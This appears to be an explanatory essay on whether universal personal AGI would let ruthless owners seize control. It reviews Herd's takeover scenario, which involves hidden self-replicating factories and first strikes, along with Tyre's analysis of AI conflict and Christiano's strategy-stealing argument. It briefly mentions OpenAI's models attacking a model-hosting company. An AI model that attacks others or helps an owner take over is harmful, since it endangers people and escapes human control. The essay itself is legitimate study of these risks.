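# Would giving everyone a personal AGI let bad actors pull ahead?

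## What a personal AGI is and what the dispute is about

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do, and a personal AGI is one that follows a single owner's orders. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" as one of three main goals for OpenAI, the company they lead, which makes ChatGPT. They argue that widely shared power makes societies more resilient. The opposing worry is that "everyone" includes people who would use such a system to dominate the rest.

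Suppose that a million people each receive a personal AGI on the same day, and that the AGIs are equally capable and obey their owners. Nearly all the owners would refuse to hurt others badly to get ahead, but a few are ruthless. For simplicity, assume also that these million people start with equal shares of all the world's resources. An owner's share is their holdings divided by everybody's holdings, so it changes only if their holdings grow faster or slower than the total, whether by producing more or by taking from others. If every AGI doubles its owner's holdings each year, the world becomes far richer, but each share stays at one millionth. The dispute is about whether the ruthless few would outgrow the others, for how long, and whether a larger share would ever give them power over everyone else.

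### The terms

In this debate, a bad actor is an owner willing to gain resources or power by seriously harming others. A decent owner will not do so, even if refusing slows the growth of their own resources or power. Decent owners need not be modest or generous, and some may want very much to be rich.

The AGIs' obedience is called intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do whatever its owner wants. An AI with value alignment acts on good values, and so refuses some of its owner's orders. Seth Herd (2024), in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, argues that researchers often misunderstand each other because they use "alignment" for both. He expects developers to aim for intent alignment first, because it doesn't require them to define good values and it lets the owner question, correct or shut down a system that has misunderstood something. It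 also suits the people in charge, who by definition prefer their own values to the aggregate of humanity's. The drawback, in Herd's words, is that it "leaves fallible, selfish humans in charge".

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a newsletter post, defines value alignment more loosely, as the AI acting in accordance with "my values". By that definition, an AI that shared a ruthless owner's outlook would count as value-aligned. The dispute over personal AGI needs the stricter sense because it depends on whether the system would ever refuse. If every AGI declined to help with serious harm, a bad actor would have to do the harmful part without an AGI's help.

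Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, with each improvement speeding the next. Altman and Pachocki expect the pace of progress to depend mainly on AI doing AI research within a few years. Self-replicating production means automated factories and robots that can build more of themselves. An owner who had both would depend much less on workers, suppliers and lenders. Today these people limit how fast anyone can grow, and they also notice what those they deal with are doing. An owner's head start is how long they pursue all-out growth before the other owners do.

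"Resources" covers money, computing power, energy, factories and influence (the ability to get other people and institutions to act). Each converts only imperfectly into the others. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* puts the hardware behind that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at more than 100,000 graphics processors on a site in Texas. Someone who received a copy of the finished model would not receive the processors and would struggle to train its successor. Influence is harder to count than the other resources. An owner can gain money by fraud but lose the trust of banks and business partners, so anyone who claims that bad actors would "pull ahead" has to specify in which resource.

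### Four versions of the scenario

People who argue about personal AGI often make different assumptions about how ordinary owners' systems compare with the best one in existence, and about whether anyone other than the owner can limit what their system does.

The thought experiment above gives everyone the same system. People who expect decent owners to keep the upper hand usually reason from this version, because it lets them argue that many other AGIs can do whatever a bad actor's AGI can do. But it doesn't specify each owner's resources, so a billionaire could still run far more copies of the system than a pensioner.

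In a tiered version, many people have systems close to the frontier while a few have better ones. AI companies already release their models somewhat like this. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected customers before the general public, as Constellation Research reported, and it has not released a later model, Astra 6.1, at all. Spider's Web's *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (2026), a Polish account of Altman's Vanity Fair interview, reports his explanation that the company judged that model too risky to release in the form it had planned. Writers who think a few people will end up in control whatever happens usually have the tiered version in mind. Its effect on the threat from bad actors depends on who has the best systems. Decent people in the top tier could restrain a ruthless owner of a weaker system, but if a bad actor has one of the best systems, other people's access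 to near-frontier ones is less reassuring.

A provider may also rent out AGIs that run on its own computers, which lets it refuse certain orders, watch for misuse and close accounts. OpenAI's plan to supply everyone is closest to this version, but the company's stated aims are in tension. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* describes a balance of power in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest and no malicious individual can trivially harm thousands or millions of people. It also says individuals should have broad control over almost all aspects of their tools. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company may at times have to trade away some empowerment. According to Spider's Web, Altman objects to a future in which a small group decides what everyone else is allowed to have. A provider that sets limits for the whole world is, to some extent, such a group, so renting does not reassure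 people who fear concentrated power.

Finally, people may own their systems outright, with only the limits they choose. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) considers this case and is the essay that states the pessimistic view most directly. In it, AGIs that follow orders and can improve themselves spread to a growing number of independent holders, which is known as proliferation. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) had earlier considered a related danger, that a very large number of people could build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe version. Bergal thought this more likely if the computing power available to individuals grew quickly and if organisations were bad at keeping their software secret. She was concerned with unsafe systems, whereas Herd assumes that alignment has been solved and sees the danger in the owners.

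Open-weight models are the closest thing today to outright ownership, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. A reader replying to Herd observed that such a model's good values are easy to remove without much loss of ability, which would turn a value-aligned system into a merely obedient one. Altman supports open models, though Spider's Web reports that he told his interviewer he expects them to cause a wave of cybersecurity problems.

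These versions can overlap. A million people could rent or own equal systems, and in either case a smaller group could have better ones. But an argument that works for one version may fail for another. For example, closing a bad actor's account is an option only when a provider runs the system, and the reply that everyone has the same tools is much weaker once somebody has better ones.

### Growing richer, staying ahead and taking control

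"Pulling ahead" can refer to any of three outcomes, and the evidence needed for each is different.

A bad actor would almost certainly grow richer in a world full of AGIs, because nearly everyone would. They could still fall behind: if their holdings double while other people's triple, they are richer than before but have a smaller share of the total.

To gain a lasting lead, a bad actor must pull ahead of the others and keep them from catching up. In the earlier example of a million equal owners, if one owner's holdings grow tenfold while everyone else's stay the same, that owner is far ahead of any other individual but holds only about 0.001% of the total. If the others then start growing at the same rate as the leader, the leader keeps the tenfold advantage over each of them, but its share of the total stays at about 0.001%.

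Control means that the bad actor can decide what everyone else may do, and nobody else can reverse it. Holding most of the world's resources might be enough, and so might a weapon that nobody could withstand. The offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend, therefore matters here as much as wealth does. If attacking takes very few resources, an owner with a small share could do enormous damage, though that would not by itself give them control. Another reader who replied to Herd pointed out that an attacker who cannot stop other people from building new AIs can win at first and still be displaced later.

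An argument for the first of these outcomes does not establish the last. For instance, showing that fraud pays would explain how a bad actor gets richer, but it would take several more steps to show how that person could come to rule the world. The distinction also matters to those who favour wide access. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman warned in September 2026 that AI could go very badly if humans lost control of it or if power concentrated in a single person or company. If a ruthless owner of a personal AGI took control, wide access would have led to the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

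### How today's assistants differ

Products on sale in late 2026 resemble personal AGIs in some respects. On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each dot gets its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working towards its user's goals after the user has left. The typical jobs are modest, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mentions scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems.

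People disagree about whether the underlying model is already an AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who personally believes that the company has reached AGI but leaves users to judge whether Astra qualifies. Altman had earlier called the term "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The label matters less than what an owner can do with the product, which is far from what the scenario describes.

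A dot is a rented system with limits. When it does background research unprompted, it has read-only access to the user's apps, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta's Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026), and the user has to handle sensitive steps such as changing a password. OpenAI also advises people to check consequential work, because dots make mistakes. In OpenAI's own evaluation, Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly, 89% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the figure is relative and doesn't show how often such outcomes still occur. Dots also know little about their users' lives away from a screen. In an interview reported in Antena 3's *OpenAI construiește o nouă „casă" pentru AI*, Altman said that his AI could not easily follow a conversation in a room, or realise that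 someone had just walked in and that it should keep a secret.

They are also far from universal. Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces Dots That Keep Working After You Log Off* (2026) reports that each eligible subscriber gets one dot and that people on the free tier or the cheaper Plus plan get none. At launch, OpenAI also excluded individual Pro subscribers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

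The largest difference concerns growth. Dots act through apps, a browser and a computer, and do not come with factories that can build more factories. Herd himself places self-replicating production in remote locations "a handful of years past human-level AGI". Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of AI research by March 2028, but they mean research inside OpenAI, alongside its own researchers. The scenario also assumes that AI systems are obedient, but current ones are not always so. When OpenAI discusses risks that do not originate with malicious humans, it cites the recent Hugging Face incident, in which its models attacked a company that hosts AI models.

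### Where the positions part

Herd and others who share his fear think the least scrupulous owner would be the first to use an AGI for all-out growth, and that this head start would compound until that owner had control. Their opponents argue that decent owners, who have the same tools and most of the resources, could copy any strategy that works and so keep their share. This claim is known as the strategy-stealing assumption. A third view is that a few people will end up in control however many personal AGIs there are, because a small number of companies or governments will own the best systems and the means to run them.

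Much of this disagreement is about four questions. The first is how long a head start would have to last to turn a small share into a dominant one, which depends on growth rates. The second is whether ruthlessness is an advantage, since harming people can bring quick gains but also make enemies. The third is who would hold which systems, where the parties make different assumptions, particularly about whether a bad actor's AGI would be as strong and as obedient as everyone else's. The fourth is whether an owner could build up factories and computing power in secret, or whether others would notice in time to stop it.

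## The case that a ruthless owner would pull ahead first

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (August 2024) that if AGIs follow orders and spread to more and more people, someone will eventually tell one to take over, which could lead to extinction or a permanent dystopia. He published the essay partly in the hope that someone would talk him out of this conclusion. In replying to comments, he narrowed his claim to one about which owner would act first.

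### From obedient AGIs to a takeover

The argument starts by assuming that solving alignment will give people AGIs that obey their owners. Herd expects this partly because developers have motives to prefer obedience. He also told one reader that every method he could think of for giving an AI good values would work equally well for making it obey a particular person. If he is right, research on value alignment will not prevent people from getting obedient systems. Another reader thought that politics might prevent this, because the public would not argue for long about AI that enabled serious cybercrime.

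The next premise is that nobody prevents the spread of AGI. Its first holders could try to stop anyone else from getting it, which writers in this field call a pivotal act. Herd thinks this would be hard if AI improves gradually, because early systems could not do anything as dramatic as melting the world's AI chips with microscopic robots. The first holders would instead have to break into rival projects, sabotage them and then watch everyone who might start again. The attempt could fail or escalate into a nuclear conflict, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

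Two days after posting the essay, Herd revised this part of it. The alternative now looked so bad to him that he expected the first groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. His argument is therefore about what would happen if a million people owned self-improving AGIs, as they would if everyone had a personal AGI. He does not predict that this will happen.

The AGIs must also be able to improve themselves without human help. One reader pointed out that early systems would more likely only help with this, by doing research and helping to plan the training of their successors. Even that takes either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to run in secret, or extremely precise manufacturing. Herd replied that he meant systems that need no human involvement. He expected the danger to arrive only once roughly human-level robots were on sale, which he thought would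 take ten years or less. He feared that people would grow complacent about widespread AGI in the meantime. The reader expected at least two or three years in which AI matched most people at most tasks but could not fully improve itself.

An owner with such a system could hide, set up self-replicating production, and use the output to make the AGI more intelligent and develop new weapons. Herd argues that this owner could bypass computer networks, even if AGIs make them much more secure, as some people hope. If ordinary factories were too easy to find, the owner could build underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. Because the factories would build more factories, even a small operation could become very large if it stayed hidden long enough.

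Finally, Herd thinks that the first owner to attack would probably win. He lists some methods in ascending order of effectiveness: drone or missile strikes on rival owners and the data centres that house their AGIs, deepfakes that provoke nuclear launches, objects dropped from orbit, and making the sun explode. He doesn't explain how the last would work, but his argument depends on his more general view that setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one. If defenders could withstand whatever the hidden factories produced, the factories' owner would be rich but would not control anybody.

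Herd gives no probabilities for these steps. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time, which is still alarming. Many owners could also make many attempts, so one failed takeover would not make the world safe from the next.

### A game with one round

Herd compares the owners' situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the usual two-player version, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they betray each other than if they cooperate. Fear of retaliation can keep them cooperating if they expect to play again. Herd's version has only one round, because a successful attacker leaves nobody able to retaliate. Each new AGI owner is also another player who might betray the rest.

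The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma fits ruthless owners better than decent ones. Suppose a decent owner values continued peace at 3, striking first and winning at 2, and being attacked at 0, and that a first strike always works. If nobody else is going to attack, this owner does best by leaving the others alone, whereas in a real prisoner's dilemma striking would be better even then. But once the chance that somebody else will attack rises above one third, striking first has the higher expected value. A ruthless owner who values winning at 3 and peace at 2 will strike whatever the others intend.

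Fear of a few ruthless owners could therefore push ordinary owners into attacking. Herd returned to this in a 2026 essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human). He argues that competition for power makes people behave worse, and that rivals with their own AGIs may feel pressed to do something drastic. Fully decent owners would still refuse to attack, so they would have to hope that nobody else did.

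Herd does think humanity could survive for a while with a handful of very powerful AIs under different governments, though not indefinitely unless the AIs found better ways to coordinate than anyone has yet proposed. The nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war so far, but there are only nine of them. A reader suggested agreements to share the fast-growing wealth, and Herd agreed that these would weaken the urge to strike first. But he worried that unchecked spread would eventually put AGIs in the hands of "teenagers and other malcontents", whose urges are often irrational.

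Another reader observed that all the owners would have superhuman advice, and that their AGIs would presumably tell them if fighting was likely to end in disaster and cooperation would leave most of them better off. Herd replied that he hoped a cooperative solution existed but wasn't sure. Even if it does, an owner can ignore the advice or, as the reader admitted, order the AGI to shut up.

### Why the worst owner would start first

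The essay's original version has an obvious weakness, because everyone else has an AGI too. A reader pointed this out to Herd and added that defenders could also use exponential growth. Herd said the objection helped him clarify his concern that "a bad actor will be the first to go all-out exponential". He thought better people would be reluctant to turn the moon, let alone the Earth, over to military and industrial production, or to upend the world's power structure.

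This argument is much better than the original because the bad actor no longer needs a superior AGI or a secret technique. The advantage comes entirely from other people's hesitation. Suppose all the AGIs could grow their owners' holdings equally fast, but one owner gives the order today and the others wait. By the time they start, the first owner is ahead of each of them, and the gap may be enormous if growth is fast enough. The gap depends on how fast holdings grow and how long the others wait, and Herd doesn't estimate either.

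He has two kinds of hesitation in mind. The first is that people with scruples hesitate to risk mass destruction, so they put off aggressive moves that might win. This follows almost directly from what it means to be a decent owner. The second is that they would hesitate to grow, which is less clear because an automated factory in a desert need not hurt anyone. Some of them would hold back out of respect for the law, the landscape or their neighbours, but others might build as fast as they could.

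One reader commented that the United States did not block the Soviet atomic project before the Soviet Union had a bomb, although doing so might have preserved the American monopoly. This supports the idea that the holder of a decisive weapon may decline to use it. But the United States kept adding to its own arsenal during those years, so the case does not support the idea that such a holder would also decline to build.

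Herd's claim also requires nearly all the decent owners to wait. If a few of them went all-out when the bad actor did, he would have rivals of a similar size from the beginning. A population of a million would probably include some unusually ambitious people with ordinary scruples, and they might well outnumber the ruthless.

### How many owners it takes to include a ruthless one

The least speculative part of the argument is that wide ownership would include somebody dangerous. Suppose each owner has a probability *p*, say one in 100,000, of being willing to attempt a takeover, independently of the others. Among *N* owners, the expected number of willing ones is *pN*, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

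| Owners | Expected number willing | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Nobody knows what proportion of people would be willing to use a personal AGI ruthlessly, but if ownership were very wide, even a tiny proportion would almost certainly include someone. If all of the roughly eight billion people on Earth had a personal AGI and just one in a billion was willing to use it ruthlessly, there would be about eight such owners, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.9%.

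The proportion of people willing to attempt a takeover matters much more when there are few owners. The 0.1% in the first row assumes that the hundred owners are a random sample of humanity, but the people who run governments and AI companies have competed for their positions. In his 2026 essay, Herd himself suspects that powerful people have somewhat worse temperaments than average. If one in a hundred of them were willing to attempt a takeover, a group of a hundred would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Restricting ownership to a small group reduces the risk only if its members are not much worse than other people.

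"Willing" can also mean different things. Many people would commit fraud for money, and some would hurt others for it, but far fewer would hide a robot army underground and risk killing millions. The first two groups are bad actors in the broad sense, but Herd's scenario needs someone from the last. The proportion could change over time. If Herd is right that rivalry makes people worse, an owner who at first had no thought of attacking might decide to do so after watching the neighbours build up their forces for a few years.

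The calculation gives good reason to believe that a willing owner would exist, but no information about whether that owner would succeed. With equal shares, the ten willing owners in a million would together hold 0.001% of all resources. They would still have to grow without attracting attention, find a weapon that worked, and use it before anyone stopped them. Herd thinks one success would be enough because AI, unlike a firearm, does not give each person a small, fixed amount of power. He compares it to "a gun that can turn into a nuke", and this is largely why he would now rather see a few people in control than many.

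### The earlier worry about a vulnerable world

Some of this reasoning predates Herd's essay. The title of Bergal's 2020 piece, *AGI in a vulnerable world*, echoes a hypothesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked what would happen if somebody invented a very destructive weapon that was cheap and easy to make. *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world* summarises his thought experiment, in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from a battery and two pieces of glass. Terrorists, malcontents and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then blow up most cities, and they wouldn't need to be richer or cleverer than anyone else to do it.

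Bergal reasoned from the state of machine learning at the time, when large organisations made most of the progress but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers shared their methods openly, and an organisation that stopped doing so could find it harder to recruit. She also doubted that the leading organisations could stop well-funded thieves from taking their software, and some of those thieves might resort to extortion. In one of her scenarios, which is close to Herd's, somebody builds a safe AGI first, but it cannot protect the world from the unsafe ones that follow.

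One of her readers guessed that anybody able to build an unsafe AGI would have about a 1% chance of doing it, so the world could expect one when roughly a hundred groups had the ability. Another reader thought 1% was far too optimistic, having talked to two people who considered building AGI an important personal goal. One of them had professed to be "prepared to walk over bodies to build this thing". Two conversations are very weak evidence, as the reader acknowledged, but they suggest that the people who most want a powerful technology may not be typical.

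A commenter on Bergal's essay imagined one AGI that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker systems at $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each tier costs $10 billion in total, and the commenter expected the many weaker systems to be more powerful together than the best one. But this is not reassuring if running an extra copy is cheap compared with developing the system, because there would then be many copies of the best AGI. It would matter a great deal who used those copies, and whether the developer kept them for itself or sold access.

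Everyone can have a personal AGI only if copies are cheap, which is the less reassuring case. If the developer sells copies to anyone, decent people will own most of them. But if somebody steals the software, they can run as many copies as they can get processors for.

Bergal's worry about numbers applies even when every system is perfectly obedient, and other writers have also shifted the emphasis toward risks that don't depend on AI disobeying. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the risk because they find it implausible that an AI would go rogue.

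### Why nobody decent would have acted earlier

One person who replied to Bergal doubted that very many people would ever be able to build AGI. In this person's view, a few people would be able to build it first, one of them probably would, and things would then quickly get either much better or much worse.

A reader of Herd's essay used a similar idea to object that two of its claims directly conflict. Herd holds that early AGI owners would find it hard to stop AGI from spreading, and also that a later owner could defeat everyone by attacking first. The reader argued that if one attacker can beat the whole world, a well-meaning group with the same abilities could have stopped the spread. If stopping it was too difficult for that group, the attacker cannot stop people from building new AGIs either, and will not stay on top for long.

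Herd answered that an intervention could succeed and still be difficult. It might also be so bloody that decent people would put it off until only bloodier options remained. Worse, he added, the person who finally intervened might be the worst actor rather than the best, because both would have the means but only the worst would be willing to use them.

This reply removes the contradiction, but it makes the argument depend much more on psychology. The argument now requires the early holders of AGI to stay unwilling to act for as long as they still could, even while their own systems explain what will happen if they don't. That is hard to reconcile with Herd's later prediction that these groups probably would act. If they did act and succeeded, a million people would never come to own self-improving AGIs, and the danger would come from whoever had prevented it.

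The objection also leaves out how AGI would improve over time. An AGI that is too weak to shut down every rival project this year might have a successor that could defeat every rival in five years. Herd assumes gradual progress, which is compatible with this. But decent owners would also have better systems by then, and could use them for monitoring and defense. The first attack would be decisive only if five years of progress had helped attackers more than defenders.

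### The conditions under which one attacker is enough

Herd credits Eli Tyre with a more systematic version of the same logic. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre asks what conflict between AIs would have to be like for a pivotal act to be needed to prevent it. He starts with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist. In it, a superintelligence orders proteins by email, persuades someone to mix them, and uses the result to build microscopic weapons that could kill everyone almost simultaneously.

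Tyre concludes that the case for stopping such a system in advance holds only if somebody could cheaply or quietly develop a way of fighting that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side.

To explain what it means to favour intelligence, he imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150. If the less intelligent AI needs only a few extra drones to make up the difference, resources decide the outcome, and the large majority of owners can feel fairly safe. If no realistic number would be enough, a small lead in intelligence is worth more than a huge lead in wealth.

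Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and a complicated development process, so governments have been able to limit them to about nine countries. Tyre sees very little hope that the world could have kept the bomb from spreading if it had needed only some metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current.

He thinks both conditions will probably hold, because defenders have to protect themselves against every kind of attack, including kinds nobody has thought of, while an attacker needs only one that works. Even if defenders were safe for now, he expects the next generation of AIs to open up new technologies within months, any of which might favour attackers.

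The history of warfare gives some reason to doubt this. A reader pointed out to Tyre that Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still failed to overwhelm it. German submarines had a great advantage over Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. Tyre responds that aggressors usually want to take things rather than destroy everything, and that one-sided conflicts may be missing from the record because they ended quickly or never began. He says he is unsure what to make of the point. It is also a serious objection to Herd's argument, since an owner who wins on one front has not necessarily taken control.

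Tyre thinks that if the conditions failed, a large number of reasonably well-aligned AIs could defeat an attack by the most powerful system, provided that it was not too far ahead of the second best and the AIs did not collude. The AIs might police one another, because each would know that it could not overthrow the rest and would do better by helping to punish anyone who tried.

Tyre wrote about AIs that nobody controls and that are smarter than everything around them. When everyone has the same personal AGI, a bad actor has no such advantage at first. To pull ahead, they would need either a cheap weapon that works against equally intelligent defenders or a head start long enough to build a more intelligent system.

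The second possibility could unfold gradually. Tyre describes how an AI with superior intelligence might take over slowly if every quick method failed. It makes money on the stock market, develops better products or advances faster in AI research, and its gains compound over months and years. It waits until it has more resources as well as more intelligence, and then perhaps attacks with far more drones than its opponents can field. A ruthless owner could follow the same plan with an obedient AGI, and much of what they did before the last step would look like ordinary business success.

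## The case that decent owners would keep the upper hand

If a ruthless owner grows slowly and looks like an ordinary business success, as in Tyre's last example, everyone else has years to respond. People who favour wide access expect the response to be overwhelming, because decent owners would have their own AGIs and nearly all the world's resources.

### Two arguments about decent owners

The claim that most people wouldn't misuse a personal AGI can support two arguments. The rarity argument is that misuse will be rare because most owners are decent. The containment argument is that decent owners will use their own AGIs to stop people who misuse theirs.

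The rarity of bad actors is reassuring when each misuse does limited harm. If ten owners in a million turn to fraud and each cheats a thousand people, there are 10,000 victims. That is serious, but most people are unaffected, and halving the number of fraudsters would halve the damage. A takeover is different because one success is enough. If each of ten ruthless owners had an independent 20% chance of taking control, the chance that at least one would succeed is 89%. Halving the number of ruthless owners would only lower that chance to 67%.

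The containment argument is about the 20%. Suppose again that a million owners have equal shares and ten of them are ruthless. If the decent owners put just 1% of their resources into protection and the ruthless ones pool everything for an attack, the defenders still commit about 1,000 times as much as the attackers. The attack could succeed only if it took vastly fewer resources than the defence.

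But this assumes that the defence protects everybody at once, as a software update or a police force can. If each owner had to guard their own home, the attackers could concentrate on one home at a time and outspend its owner 1,000 to one. Decent owners therefore have to act together before the attack has succeeded, and their numbers alone don't guarantee that they will.

### Altman and Musk's answer to "Dr. Evil"

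Altman used both arguments when he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015. In an exchange quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked whether they would be empowering a Dr. Evil who used their technology. Altman replied that humanity can contain its bad elements because most people are good, and he thought it likely that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared the alternative, a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

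Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, replied that OpenAI should worry less about Dr. Evil than about "Dr. Amoral", who skips safety testing because it would slow him down. He thought humanity would be lucky if anybody, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligence. If a careful "Dr. Good" published his designs while he was still testing them, Dr. Amoral would download them and switch the AI on. Alexander compared this to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb out of car parts, when a mistake would usually blow up the hemisphere.

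The personal AGI scenario assumes that owners can control their systems, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly. But Alexander and Herd both expect the person with the fewest qualms to act first, though Alexander describes someone careless and Herd someone ruthless.

Alexander also considered what would happen if AIs were obedient. He granted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since there would then be many roughly equal AIs and it would matter who controlled them. But he thought wide access would be unnecessary even then, because a government that noticed somebody becoming a quarter as powerful as itself would probably act. Governments would fail to stop an owner only if AI improved so fast that the owner's AI could defeat the American military before anyone responded. Alexander argued that in that case wide access would be dangerous,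 and nobody should be giving bad actors the research.

This is a good argument against relying on wide access to stop criminals, but it is weaker against people who want wide access as protection from governments and large companies. Alexander preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but he thought human extinction would be far worse. Readers who consider a permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction will weigh the risks differently.

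Others at the time pointed to the hardware that building an AI would require. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, conceded in a passage Willison quotes on his blog that publishing everything could help "someone unscrupulous" build an unsafe AI if progress was sudden and safe AI was harder to build, but he specified that this person would need an overwhelming amount of hardware. He thought OpenAI should share its science less as it got closer to building AI, though everyone should still benefit from the result. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing. He wanted openness partly to turn public opinion against big, secret projects.

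More than ten years later, Alexander accepts much of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he and other critics had not known how much AI would depend on computing power and training. They had assumed that anyone with a leaked algorithm could become a leading AI developer. Today, people can use an open-weight model but can't improve on it. He is now neutral about such models. He expects criminals to use them for hacking until governments ban them, but he allows that believers in a "good guy with an AI" may be right.

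Alexander thinks it is safe to wait because small disasters will come before large ones. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and governments to panic after the first few deaths. He makes an exception for a superintelligence that plans to take over, since it would hide its intentions until it was ready. A ruthless owner with an obedient AGI could do the same, so Alexander's reason for optimism applies much more to impulsive bad actors than to patient ones.

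### If everyone's resources can grow equally fast

In the comments on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the reader whose objection led Herd to say that the worst owner would start first made a more detailed case than Herd's answer suggests. The reader agreed that people were the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, but expected attackers to have far fewer resources than defenders and pointed out that real wars do not favour attackers so strongly that defence is pointless. The reader thought biotechnology came closest to being a field in which the first to attack wins, but saw no reason to think that every other field was like it.

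Herd replied that his hidden factories almost completely change the logic of earlier conflicts. The reader answered that defenders' resources can grow exponentially too. If attackers start with resources *A* and defenders with *D*, and both multiply their resources by *G*, the ratio between them is

*AG* / *DG* = *A* / *D*.

If everyone's resources grow by the same factor, each group's share stays the same, however large the growth. Ten ruthless owners who start with 0.001% of the world's resources still have 0.001% after everyone has become a thousand times richer.

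It cancels out only if both sides grow by the same factor in the same period, and Herd went on to deny that they would. Even if he is wrong, equal growth may not keep people safe. Suppose a weapon that could kill everyone costs a thousand times what the ruthless owners have today. Once everybody is a thousand times richer, those owners can buy it, although their share of the total hasn't changed. By then, the decent majority would need to have spent some of its own new wealth on developing a defence that works.

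Whether such defences are possible is largely a technological question, and participants in this discussion had little evidence on it. One reader called the offence-defence balance "a giant crux" and was astonished to know of no literature on it. The reader's only sources were an old forum post and a Twitter poll with 30 votes, in which offence won.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The idea that decent owners could copy whatever works is called "strategy-stealing", a term from game theory. In some two-player games, the second player provably has no guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it. "Stealing" a strategy here means copying it, so the other player can still use it.

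Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to a future in which people compete with AIs that have different goals. Christiano assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a comparable strategy that would gain it a similar amount of "flexible influence", which is influence useful for many purposes, such as money or computing power. People can accumulate it before deciding what they ultimately want.

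In Christiano's example, people control 99% of the world's resources and the AIs control 1%. He credits the researcher Jessica Taylor with the argument that people should then end up with at least 99% in expectation:

1. The people divide into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, so that there are 100 equal parties, including the AIs.
2. Each human group acquires influence as effectively as the AIs do, if necessary by copying them.
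3. Nothing now distinguishes one party's prospects from another's, so all of them have the same expected share of influence in the end.
4. The shares add up to 100%, so each party expects 1%, and the 99 human groups together expect 99%.

The same reasoning applies to ruthless owners. If ten of a million equal owners are ruthless, the 999,990 decent ones can form 99,999 groups of ten. Each group can do whatever the ruthless ten do, and together the groups can expect to keep 99.999% of the total.

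A majority can copy a minority's plans in this way, but some of the majority's plans are too big for a minority to copy. People who hold 99% of all resources can carry out many copies of a plan that uses 1% of them. The minority can't attempt a plan that takes 60%, such as buying up most of the world's computer chips or inspecting every large factory. If the assumption holds, the majority should therefore expect to keep at least its 99%, and it could do better by working together to shut the minority down.

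The qualification "in expectation" matters. With a hundred parties, each has an expected share of 1% if all are certain to end up with 1%, but also if one party will win everything and each has a 1% chance of being the winner. The second case is much less comforting. If ten owners in a million are ruthless, the chance that one of them wins is only 0.001%, but somebody would still have total control. The winner would almost certainly be a decent owner, so decent owners would have kept the upper hand as a class even though nearly all of them had lost everything.

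The argument also depends on conditions that may not hold. The decent owners' AGIs have to be as capable as the ruthless owners', a strategy has to work equally well for both, and decent owners have to adopt it in time. Taylor's mathematical results are narrower than the informal argument. One covers only a very specific type of game, and another requires a coalition to know the other players' strategies in advance, which it wouldn't if the build-up were secret. However, decent owners might not need to see a plan to use the same one, because their own equally capable AGIs could think of it independently.

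Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, doubted in the comments that people could reliably copy an AI's strategies, since some may be too complex or subtle for them to understand. He also argued that an AI that defers to its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't have to choose the strategy. The owner could tell the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than order it to start a car company because car companies are supposed to be profitable.

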